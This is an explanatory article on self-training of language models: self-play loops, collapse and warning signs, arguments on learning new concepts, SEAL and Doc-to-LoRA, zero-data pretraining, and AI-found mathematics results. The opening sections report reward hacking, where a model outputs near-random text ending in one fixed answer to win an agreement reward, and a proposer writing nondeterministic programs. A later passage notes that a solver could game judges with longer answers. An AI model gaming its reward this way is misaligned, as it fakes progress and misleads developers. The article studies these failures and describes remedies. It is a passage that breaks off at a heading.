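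The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. The reward measures only agreement, so if all 32 attempts give that answer, the vote is unanimous and every attempt earns full marks. A model might take a long time to find this strategy, but once it does, training reinforces it. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier sets led to the same collapse.

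They tried three remedies:

- They held back 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, with the correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. This kept nearly all of the gain on other tests.
- They took the labels from the original model's votes and never updated them. Training stayed stable and did about as well, because the model could no longer earn more by changing its favourite answer.
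- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse and matched the result of training on the whole set with correct answers. Choosing the easy problems by how often the original model's answers agreed worked without any answer key.

The held-back problems are a small answer key, so a developer who uses them to decide when to stop training still depends on outside information. Fixed labels avoid that dependence but remove the chance that a better solver will produce better labels for the next round.

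### Model collapse in the older sense

Researchers had already described a different route to collapse, in which each model learns, without rewards, to predict text written by the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. Rare material disappears first. If an expression occurs in 1 percent of texts and the next model trains on 200 samples, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them contains it. A model trained without the expression is unlikely to produce it, so later models probably won't learn it either.

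The usual reply is to keep the original human text in the training set, so that every generation of models still trains on the rare expression, however many samples the models add. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued for this in 2024. Shafayat and colleagues list mixing in other data and reliable checking among the proposed remedies, and say it is still unclear how far the older findings apply to training by reward.

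Preventing a decline doesn't by itself make a model better. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which developers continued next-word training on a model's own filtered output, and this was not enough for sustained improvement.

### Checking the problems or checking the answers

Absolute Zero uses Python both to screen problems and to mark answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) switched these uses on and off separately to find out which one keeps training stable. A model with 4 billion weights wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A strict filter admitted a program only if it ran and produced the same output twice. With the filter off, anything in the right format could enter.

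The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on how many of 16 attempts agreed. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns one whole number.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
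|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| on | true output | true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | true output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| on | claimed output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| off | true output | true output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| off | claimed output | true output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | true output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| off | claimed output | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

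With the filter on, training worked with every reward tested, even agreement among the solver's own attempts. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, even when the solver's reward used the true output. The proposer had started writing programs whose output varies from run to run, for instance by printing a set, whose order Python doesn't fix. No solver can reliably predict such an output, so the reward became mostly noise.

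The proposer's reward may have encouraged this. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a problem the solver never gets right, but the formula Pu and colleagues print gives an impossible problem the maximum reward. So their result doesn't prove that every sensible reward would fail without the filter. In the toy language, where outputs can't vary, runs that rewarded true outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy without the filter instead of collapsing.

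The filter also works by running the code, so it is an external checker. In the third run in the table, the model learned from rewards that never used a correct output, but running the code in Python had still ensured that each problem had one. R-Zero has no such guarantee for its mathematics questions, because its filter measures only how well the Solver's answers agree with one another.

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which attempts can more easily converge on one wrong answer. They also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation, so the cause is uncertain. The finding is limited to the speed of collapse in Python. In the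 toy language, the run whose proposer's reward used true outputs ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### How close a model's own marks come to correct ones

Qi and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses by marking its own work. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out which islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle has a single solution, and adding people makes it harder. The researchers supplied the puzzles, so the experiment tests self-marking but not the choice of problems.

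Gemma 3 models wrote several answers to each puzzle and marked each answer several times. The researchers paired an answer the model had mostly marked right with one it had mostly marked wrong, and trained the model to prefer the first. For comparison, they also trained it on pairs built from the true solutions. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by the model with 4 billion weights.

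| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| Own marks, one round on 2–3 people | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 |
| Own marks, three rounds on 2–3 people | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 |
| Own marks, first on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| True solutions, one round on 2–3 people | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 |
| One round of own marks, then one of true solutions, both on 2–3 people | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 |

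Self-marking doubled the model's success rate on the largest puzzles, which it had never practised, to about 20 percent. Adding a round of training with correct answers raised the rate to only 30 percent. Self-marking alone therefore produced about half of the improvement that the researchers got by also using correct answers.

The gap depended heavily on the size of the model. The model with 1 billion weights hardly improved, and most settings made it worse. The model with 12 billion weights wrote feedback on its own answers, revised them, and learned from pairs in which a revision had turned a "wrong" answer into a "right" one. It solved 52.8 percent of all puzzles, compared with 53.6 percent after training on true solutions, but only about 27 percent of the largest puzzles with either method. On this task, self-marking can therefore come close to replacing correct answers, at least for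 the larger model.

The gains look more like greater reliability than new ability. Self-marking improved the chance that a single attempt was right, but barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 was. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 more varied problems, many with no answer that a program could check, it gained 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another. They suspect that the model could not reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one.

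### Where the gains run out

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers treat self-play as a training recipe and judge it by benchmark scores, without examining closely enough how the loop generates, filters and reuses its training data. It is mainly a position paper, with a few small experiments. In one, two models trained repeatedly on labels they had produced themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's score on mathematics tests had risen from 37.1 to 40.3, and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

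Training on self-made problems can keep improving a model beyond three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies this method to models that process images as well as text. After three rounds, a model with 8 billion weights had improved from 50.7 to 54.1 percent on visual mathematics, and average accuracy was still rising after five. Five rounds are too few to show whether a late collapse like the one on DAPO would follow.

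Training can stall because labels are wrong, but also because suitable problems run out. In Pu and colleagues' strictly filtered runs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was contributing new programs. It then improved more slowly by practising on old ones, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By the end of such a run, fewer than 1 percent of new proposals were eligible for training.

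Adding a few human examples may help with this. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written problems, then picks problems of medium difficulty from both these and the self-made ones.

Self-training is harder in subjects without exact answers. No program can mark an essay right or wrong, and a vote can't choose between good essays because no two are identical, so the system needs a judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 comparisons designed to show whether they favored length, formatting or a confident tone. Without written criteria, GPT-5.1 preferred the right response 54 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36 percent, which is worse than chance. With criteria for each comparison, both reached 75 percent. A solver trained against judges without criteria could score higher by writing longer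 answers or adding headings, even if its answers didn't improve.

### Warning signs

**Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls.** The reward can't reveal this failure because it comes from the loop itself. Pu and colleagues found an early sign of it when they let their filter admit a fraction of the programs that should have failed. When the filter admitted 5 percent of them, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the same type barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. At 40 percent, held-out accuracy was 0.004.

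A developer who watched only the average over several kinds of test would have missed the collapse at the 40 percent leak, because that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. Strict filtering early in training did not protect the model from a later leak. When the researchers trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then let 5 percent through, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. It was also far below the accuracy of the run that leaked 5 percent from the start, which suggests that single runs vary a lot and that 5 percent is not a reliably safe limit.

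**The problems become less varied.** Counting different wordings can miss this, because a proposer can keep changing the names and numbers in the same problem. Yu and colleagues instead used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. For example, a thousand questions divided equally among twelve unrelated kinds would score 12. When asked for 1,000 queries without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced a set that scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 produced one that scored 11.1, while 175 human-written instructions scored 20.0. Using all 175 as examples raised the score for generated queries to 29.1. Variety also affects results. When Huang, Yu and colleagues removed R-Zero's penalty for repetition, its average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

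**The problems become easier.** A rising success rate could mean that the solver has improved or that the proposer has started writing problems the solver can already solve. To find out which, a developer can save an early copy of the solver and test it on the problems from each later round. In R-Zero, the copy saved after the first round got 59 percent of that round's questions right, 53 percent of the second round's and 47 percent of the third's, so the questions were getting harder. A falling score can also mean that more of the questions are ambiguous or have no answer, so the developer still has to check a sample of them against something outside the training loop.

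## Learning concepts that were not in the training data

The models in those training loops practised on subjects that their original training text had covered at length, and they mostly became more reliable at using ideas they already had. People have come up with ideas that no earlier text contained, such as the matrix, and built fields on them. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that current language models can't do this by writing and rereading notes, because it takes a kind of learning that changes the weights.

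### Copying a learner without learning as it does

Byrnes's examples of real learning are AlphaZero, the human brain, and an older program that learned to play Atari video games. Each keeps changing its own parameters with experience, builds new skills on earlier ones, and can reach a level of skill that nobody has demonstrated to it. He distinguishes this from keeping track of information, which a longer context window or notes can help with. He says no notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without 20 years of learning.

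Byrnes doubts that a language model can pick up how people learn by training on what they wrote. He imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the moves of the Atari program as it improves from random play over a million steps, then freezing the transformer's weights and letting it play. He says the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, though the Atari program might. To do so, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effect of millions of weight changes in a different network, and the only practical way to find out what those changes would do is to make them. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory, but not the process by which that person learns.

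Researchers have trained transformers on records of other programs learning, and some papers report that the transformer learned how to learn. One commenter on Byrnes's post cited a graph in which the transformer improved faster than the program it had imitated. Byrnes replied that the transformer had probably seen that program's later, better play during training. He compared it to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then wins on the second try with the same strategy. A fair test would use training records that end well before the program reached its best, then check whether the transformer improved beyond that point. The commenter conceded that the graph didn't show such improvement.

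Another commenter trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a strategy for choosing among slot machines. The training data covered only 50 steps of play, but the network kept learning until step 100. This strategy needs little more than a count and an average for each machine, so the result is weak evidence about whether a network could imitate millions of weight changes.

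### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes's second claim is that a model's understanding has to be in its weights. He supports it with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and the transformations they describe.

1. Train a language model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it.
2. Put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window, without changing the weights.
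3. Ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, and ask it to develop the ideas further.

Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however much it wrote while thinking. He thinks a person new to the subject could make progress with the same books, given weeks or months, because her brain would change as she studied. If she could send her finished notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn from them. He adds that the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject, would not help the model either.

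His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A typical sentence in such a book explains that multiplying by an elementary matrix has the same effect as a row operation. A reader who knows neither term learns almost nothing from that sentence.

A person can reread the sentence after learning the terms, but a language model has a fixed number of layers in which to process it. Each layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed, so layer 10 can't use a conclusion that layer 60 reached on the previous page.

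Suppose a model has 80 layers and needs ten of them to work out a new concept from its definition. It can then follow a chain of at most eight new concepts, each defined in terms of the one before. If eigenvectors, the directions that a transformation stretches without turning, come ninth in the chain, the model can't work them out, even with more pages to read, because the number of layers is fixed. Familiar concepts don't use up layers because training has already built them into the weights.

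Writing gives the model more steps, because each token it produces goes back in at the first layer. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries only about 17 bits of information at most, while the activations it came from contain thousands of numbers. Byrnes also argues that the model's notes only extend the textbook. The model has to interpret them using the same weights and the same number of layers, so it looks at its own notes "with fresh eyes" every time.

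### Could better notes be enough?

The main reply to Byrnes is that good notes can shorten the chain. A model might work out in its upper layers that a matrix describes a transformation, then write a plain explanation. When it reads the explanation, an early layer could form a summary of the concept for later tokens to use. In the invented example, a note that explained eigenvectors in familiar terms might reduce the work from 90 layers to ten. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain such explanations. He doubts that a model that had never seen linear algebra could learn what eigenvectors are from any text in a single pass through its layers.

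The same commenter thinks reinforcement learning could produce better notes than a textbook. If training rewarded success on long tasks, a model might learn to write analogies suited to its own early layers, try several explanations, and notice when one hadn't helped. This could be very inefficient, but people also took a long time to develop linear algebra. The commenter agrees that current models would fail the experiment, but disputes that future models must fail it too.

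The layer argument shows that there is a limit to what a model can work out in one pass. It doesn't prove that a model couldn't overcome this limit by writing a series of notes, and Byrnes presents his conclusion as a strong prediction rather than a proof. The disagreement is over how much of a new concept a model can write down in a form it can then use quickly. The answer may depend on the concept, since a single sentence can define some new ideas in familiar terms, while others take long practice to learn.

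The same commenter argues that models may be able to automate AI research without passing Byrnes's test. Statistics, machine learning and the engineering of fast programs already have well-developed concepts, and many useful discoveries may need only those. This argument doesn't contradict Byrnes's prediction, but it makes the prediction less important in practice.

Byrnes also offers indirect evidence that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that some people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and that models do worse on unusual private code with many interdependent parts. This evidence fits his theory but could have other explanations. For example, training data supplies facts as well as concepts, and large private codebases are difficult for new human employees too. Byrnes also cites mathematicians' view that models had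 not produced useful new conceptual frameworks, though more recent mathematical results may have made that view out of date.

### Has anyone withheld a field?

Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. ARC-AGI-3 and the invented physical worlds test whether models can find unfamiliar rules, but they don't require learning a long chain of concepts that depend on one another.

Models trained only on old text come closer to testing whether a model can learn new concepts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training data ends between 1875 and 1930. One with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913 needed 30 percent more bits per byte to predict text from after its cutoff than text from before it. For a 13-billion-weight model with a cutoff of 1930, the increase was 41 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B, with a cutoff of 2023, had a 42 percent increase at its own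 cutoff, so these figures don't isolate the effect of missing concepts. They also don't show whether a textbook in the context window would help.

Linear algebra is older than any of these cutoffs, but quantum mechanics dates from the 1920s, so a researcher could give the 1913 model a quantum mechanics textbook. If the model failed to learn from it, that might be because the model is weak in general. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they gave to good answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write the answers.

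A better experiment would compare three versions of the model: one given the textbook in its context window, one trained on the textbook, and one whose original training data included the whole field. If the second version answered new questions well and the first failed, Byrnes's view would gain strong support. If both failed but the third succeeded, one textbook might be too little material, whether given in context or used for training. If all three failed, the model would be too weak for the test.

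### Writing one's own training text

If new concepts have to be in the weights, a model needs a way to add them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) trained a model to write its own study material. The method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a program fine-tunes the model on that list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the program compares several lists for the same passage and trains the model to write lists more like the one that led to the best answers.

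Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. They ran two rounds of the outer loop, each with 50 passages and five lists per passage. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, after learning from either one passage or 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
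|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own implications, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Rewriting it as a set of implications helped a lot, although these could contain no information beyond the passage and what the model writing them already knew. After training with SEAL, a small model learned at least as well from study material it wrote itself as from material written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

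People supplied the passages, questions and correct answers for the outer loop, so the model relied on an answer key to learn how to write study material. Once trained, it could write material for a new passage without one. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could also write its own test questions while it could still see the passage. This would remove the need for a key, but the model's misreadings would affect the reward.

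They chose these passages because the original model could understand them in context but could not reliably answer questions about them from memory. By contrast, the model in Byrnes's case can't make sense of the textbook, so it would probably write poor implications. A model might still learn such a book by training on one chapter before reading the next, so that each new chapter used concepts already in its weights. SEAL's results don't show whether this would work, because its passages contain facts to remember and don't build up a new subject.

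Learning chapter by chapter would also require the model to keep what it had learned. When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse. The method is also slow, because testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds. Testing the 250 lists in a round one after another would take two to three hours.

SEAL also trained a model with 1 billion weights to choose training settings for visual puzzles from a simplified part of ARC, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3. The model chose how to rotate, flip or resize the example grids, along with settings such as the number of training passes. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time (29 of 40 attempts), compared with 20 percent (8 of 40) before the outer loop and 0 percent when the model just saw the examples in context. The test had only eight puzzles,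 with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

### Updating the weights in under a second

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, avoid the slow inner loop by training a second network, a hypernetwork, to read a document and output the weight changes directly. The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the original weights:

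*W*′ = *W* + α*BA*

*W* is a table of weights, *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables, and α sets the size of the change. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 9,000 columns, it contains 18 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain only 88,000. SEAL also uses adapters of this kind, but produces them by fine-tuning.

The researchers trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts. For most texts, a larger model wrote questions, and the base model, Gemma-2-2B, answered them with the text in its context window. Training then adjusted the hypernetwork until the base model, with the adapter but without the text, gave nearly the same probabilities to each answer. The target is therefore the base model's own interpretation of the text, including any mistakes.

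On SQuAD, the adapted model reached about 82 percent of the score it got with the passage in its context. On a test that requires combining facts from long documents, it reached 86 percent. Each update took about 0.2 seconds, while ordinary fine-tuning on 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes and reached 75 percent. On two other long-document tests, the adapted model reached only about half the score it got with the document in its context. With Mistral-7B as the base model, neither the hypernetwork nor fine-tuning scored much higher on long documents than the model did with no document.

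Loading one document can also damage a model's other knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork a chapter from an unrelated book, then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. The score was 0.126, compared with 0.175 when the original model had the same chapter in its context window. When the document was the single sentence "You are a useful assistant", the score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. The researchers suggest that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training data contained no other kind. They had not trained it to preserve old knowledge, and they propose adding unrelated questions to the training data.

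In one experiment, the hypernetwork converted the activations of a model that could process images into an adapter for a text-only model. With the adapter, the text model correctly identified the main object in a photograph 75 percent of the time, choosing from ten options. Neither the text model nor the hypernetwork had been trained on images. But the text model already had concepts of the objects, such as a church and a golf ball, so the adapter gave it information about a particular picture rather than a new concept.

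*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's first choice for the next token was right 84.9 percent of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The test gave the model the correct preceding text at every step, so it measured memory of the document's wording. A student who could recite 85 percent of a linear algebra textbook this way might still be unable to solve a problem with it.

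Byrnes calls Doc-to-LoRA a cool idea but doesn't count it as real continual learning. He accepts that a system which kept training on its own output would count, because its weights would keep changing, but he doubts that it could invent useful new concepts. When a commenter mentioned a recent success in mathematics, he pointed out that the system had used the proof checker Lean to establish which proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

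### Starting from random weights

SEAL and Doc-to-LoRA both begin with a model that can already read. Premise 2 of the four-step argument is that choosing useful problems takes understanding. A stronger test of this premise would start with networks that have learned nothing. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, using two networks that started with random weights.

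The first network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language. Its eight basic instructions move along a row of memory cells, change a cell's value, repeat a step, and read or print a byte. Ten more instructions are shorthand for common combinations. The language is universal, meaning it could express any computation with enough time and memory. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a grammatical mistake. The second network, the learner, reads the bytes a program prints and predicts each next one, as a language model predicts tokens.

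The generator produces the problems, but the correct next byte comes from running the program. The machine that runs it is therefore an external checker, like the rules of Go for AlphaZero.

The generator also needs a reward for useful problems. Rewarding difficulty fails, because a program that prints random bytes is as hard to predict as possible and teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that continue the learner's recent progress. If θ is the list of the learner's weights, *e* is the current round and *y* is the program's output, the reward is

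*r* = |∇*L*(*y*; θₑ) · *P*(θₑ⸝₂ − θₑ)|

∇*L* measures how the learner's error on *y* would change if each weight changed slightly. The term in brackets is the difference between the weights at the midpoint of training so far and the current weights, and *P* rescales each weight as the training program does.

Suppose a learner has two weights and only the first has changed since the halfway point, so that the term in brackets is (3, 0). If we ignore *P*, a program the learner has already mastered gives ∇*L* = (0, 0) and earns 0. A program with ∇*L* = (0, 2) also earns 0, because learning from it would change only the second weight. A program with ∇*L* = (2, 1) earns 6, because learning from it would also change the first. Random bytes tend to earn little, because the weight changes they cause don't accumulate over time.

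### What the two networks learned

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on, measuring its error in bits per byte. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes costs 8 bits. The best error achieved with a given amount of computation *C* closely followed the curve

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*⁻ᵇ

where *E* is a floor that more computation can't get below. For web text, *b* was 0.123, so ten times the computation removed about 25 percent of the error above the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. For images, *b* was 0.145 or 0.066, depending on how the researchers arranged the pixels, compared with published values of 0.065 to 0.10.

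For DNA, *b* was 0.435, far above the published values of 0.01 to 0.06. The DNA files use only eight of the 256 byte values, so a predictor can cut its error from 8 bits to 3 by learning which values occur, without learning any biology. That may explain much of the rapid improvement.

A high value of *b* means that the error falls quickly towards its floor, but that floor may be high. In the tests below, the best error on text was above 5 bits per byte, while predicting from a simple table of English character frequencies usually gives an error between 4 and 5. The learner had learned general ways of predicting but very little about English.

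The researchers also changed the reward to see which parts mattered. The table gives the error in bits per byte for learners with 1 million weights.

| How the programs were chosen | Text | Images | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.29 |
| Same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.50 |
| Progress over the last round only | 6.39 | 7.22 | 3.22 |
| Random programs, with no generator | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.02 |
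| Standard reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 8.37 |

The standard reward clearly beat random programs, and reversing it made the learner worse than guessing. But shuffled rewards, which carry no information about which program was useful, still produced about three quarters of the standard reward's improvement over random programs on text and more than a third on images. One possible reason is that the method also saves programs, sorts them by length and by how deeply they nest their loops, and makes small changes to programs from every group. This would supply structured programs whatever the reward. As with Absolute Zero, training the system to choose good problems helped, but much of the improvement came from other parts of the loop.

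The generator improved with training. The researchers trained new learners on fixed collections of programs, and the learners whose collections included programs from later in the generator's training were better at predicting text, images and audio. By round 512, the generator had written programs that print geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci-like sequences (in which each number is the sum of the previous two). The researchers found no such programs among 164 million random ones.

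This counts against premise 2 as a general claim. A generator that began with random weights, and so with no prior understanding, learned to choose more useful problems. It relied on a machine that gave exact answers and on a measure of progress that people had designed after trying several others at small scale.

The learner could also pick up simple rules from examples in its context window, with its weights fixed. Given pairs of numbers and their sums, it first guessed common bytes and copied earlier ones. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after about eight the upper half too. It also learned to reverse strings and look up items in a list. Learners trained on random programs, or on text from randomly generated grammars, could not do all of these tasks. This shows that a network can learn to learn from its context to some extent, but addition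 is one short rule and therefore much simpler than the long chain of concepts in linear algebra.

### Structure without facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by separating two things that ordinary training data provides. One is structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. The other, which they call contingent information, is specific to a particular world or dataset, such as English spelling or the capital of France. They propose that the error depends on both:

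*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*c^β + *C*/*D*u^γ

*N* is the number of weights, *D*c is the amount of contingent information, *D*u is the amount of shared structure, and *A*, *B*, *C* and the exponents are constants. Self-play can increase *D*u for as long as there is computing power to run it, but it doesn't change *D*c. The formula is a proposed interpretation, and the experiments don't test it separately.

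"Zero data" applies only to the weight updates. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the error on web text and DNA, so some information about real data influenced the training. This affects the results for images, music and speech less. The largest model had fewer than 25 million weights. DeepSeek v4 Flash has more than 10,000 times as many, and nobody knows whether the improvement would continue at that size.

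Grammars designed to resemble language did better than self-play on text and code, but self-play did better on images, music and speech. Self-play also reduced the data needed for ordinary training. A model that started with self-play weights needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training, compared with 588 million for a model that started with random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. These figures exclude the computation used for self-play, and the difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

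## What frontier systems have found, and who checked it

In 2026, systems much larger than the self-play networks began solving problems that people had failed to solve, mostly in mathematics. The self-play networks were never given such problems. An open problem has no published solution for a model to copy, so these results are the strongest evidence against the claim that models only repeat what people gave them.

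People can easily be wrong about whether a problem is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

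### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Bloom later helped build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from 652 open ones for their interest and apparent difficulty. Each is written in the language of the proof checker Lean, and the model has to prove or disprove it. A separate program confirms that the model has done exactly that without extra assumptions, then rechecks every step. The model has no internet access, but it can use algebra software and an archive of 476,000 mathematics papers. Both the problems and the judgements therefore come from outside the model.

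Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the testers didn't count it because the solution cost $405.

They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. The table covers both sets of attempts.

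| Number on Bloom's site | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra was probably better than the other four models. Its lead of two problems could be luck, but it solved both of them every time, always for less than $300. It failed repeatedly on most of the remaining problems, in 172 attempts altogether. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000.

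One of these solutions, by Astra, disproved the conjecture in Problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. A set of *n* numbers allows 2ⁿ selections, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The ratio of the largest number to 2ⁿ is 0.5 for the first set and about 0.44 for the second. Mathematicians had found sets that lowered this ratio to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

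Astra's proof constructs the sets from a series of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural. The theorem was new, so Astra could not have copied it from its training text, although matrices, determinants and lattices were all familiar concepts.

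### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. The model had been given roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the families and special cases for another 27 percent. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems the model was given.

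When OpenAI announced a smaller set of results in August, Marcus complained in *Two critical updates re* that the company had given "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI supplied the denominator in its October release but did not list the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

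An OpenAI spokesperson told *Scientific American* that nearly all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. On average, each result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The most celebrated result did not follow this procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have a real part of exactly ½. The new 199-page paper, which people edited for readability, proves that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin region that narrows further up the strip. "If a human did this,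 it would be an instant Fields Medal," said Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, referring to one of the highest honours in mathematics, in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

Opinions of the collection as a whole are more mixed. The number theorist Frank Calegari calls its publication a turning point in the history of mathematics. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, he also says that the papers contain some outstanding ideas but are badly written and don't properly credit earlier work, and that some are wrong. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler says that there aren't enough experts to check all the papers and turn them into something other people can use.

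### What a Lean proof settles

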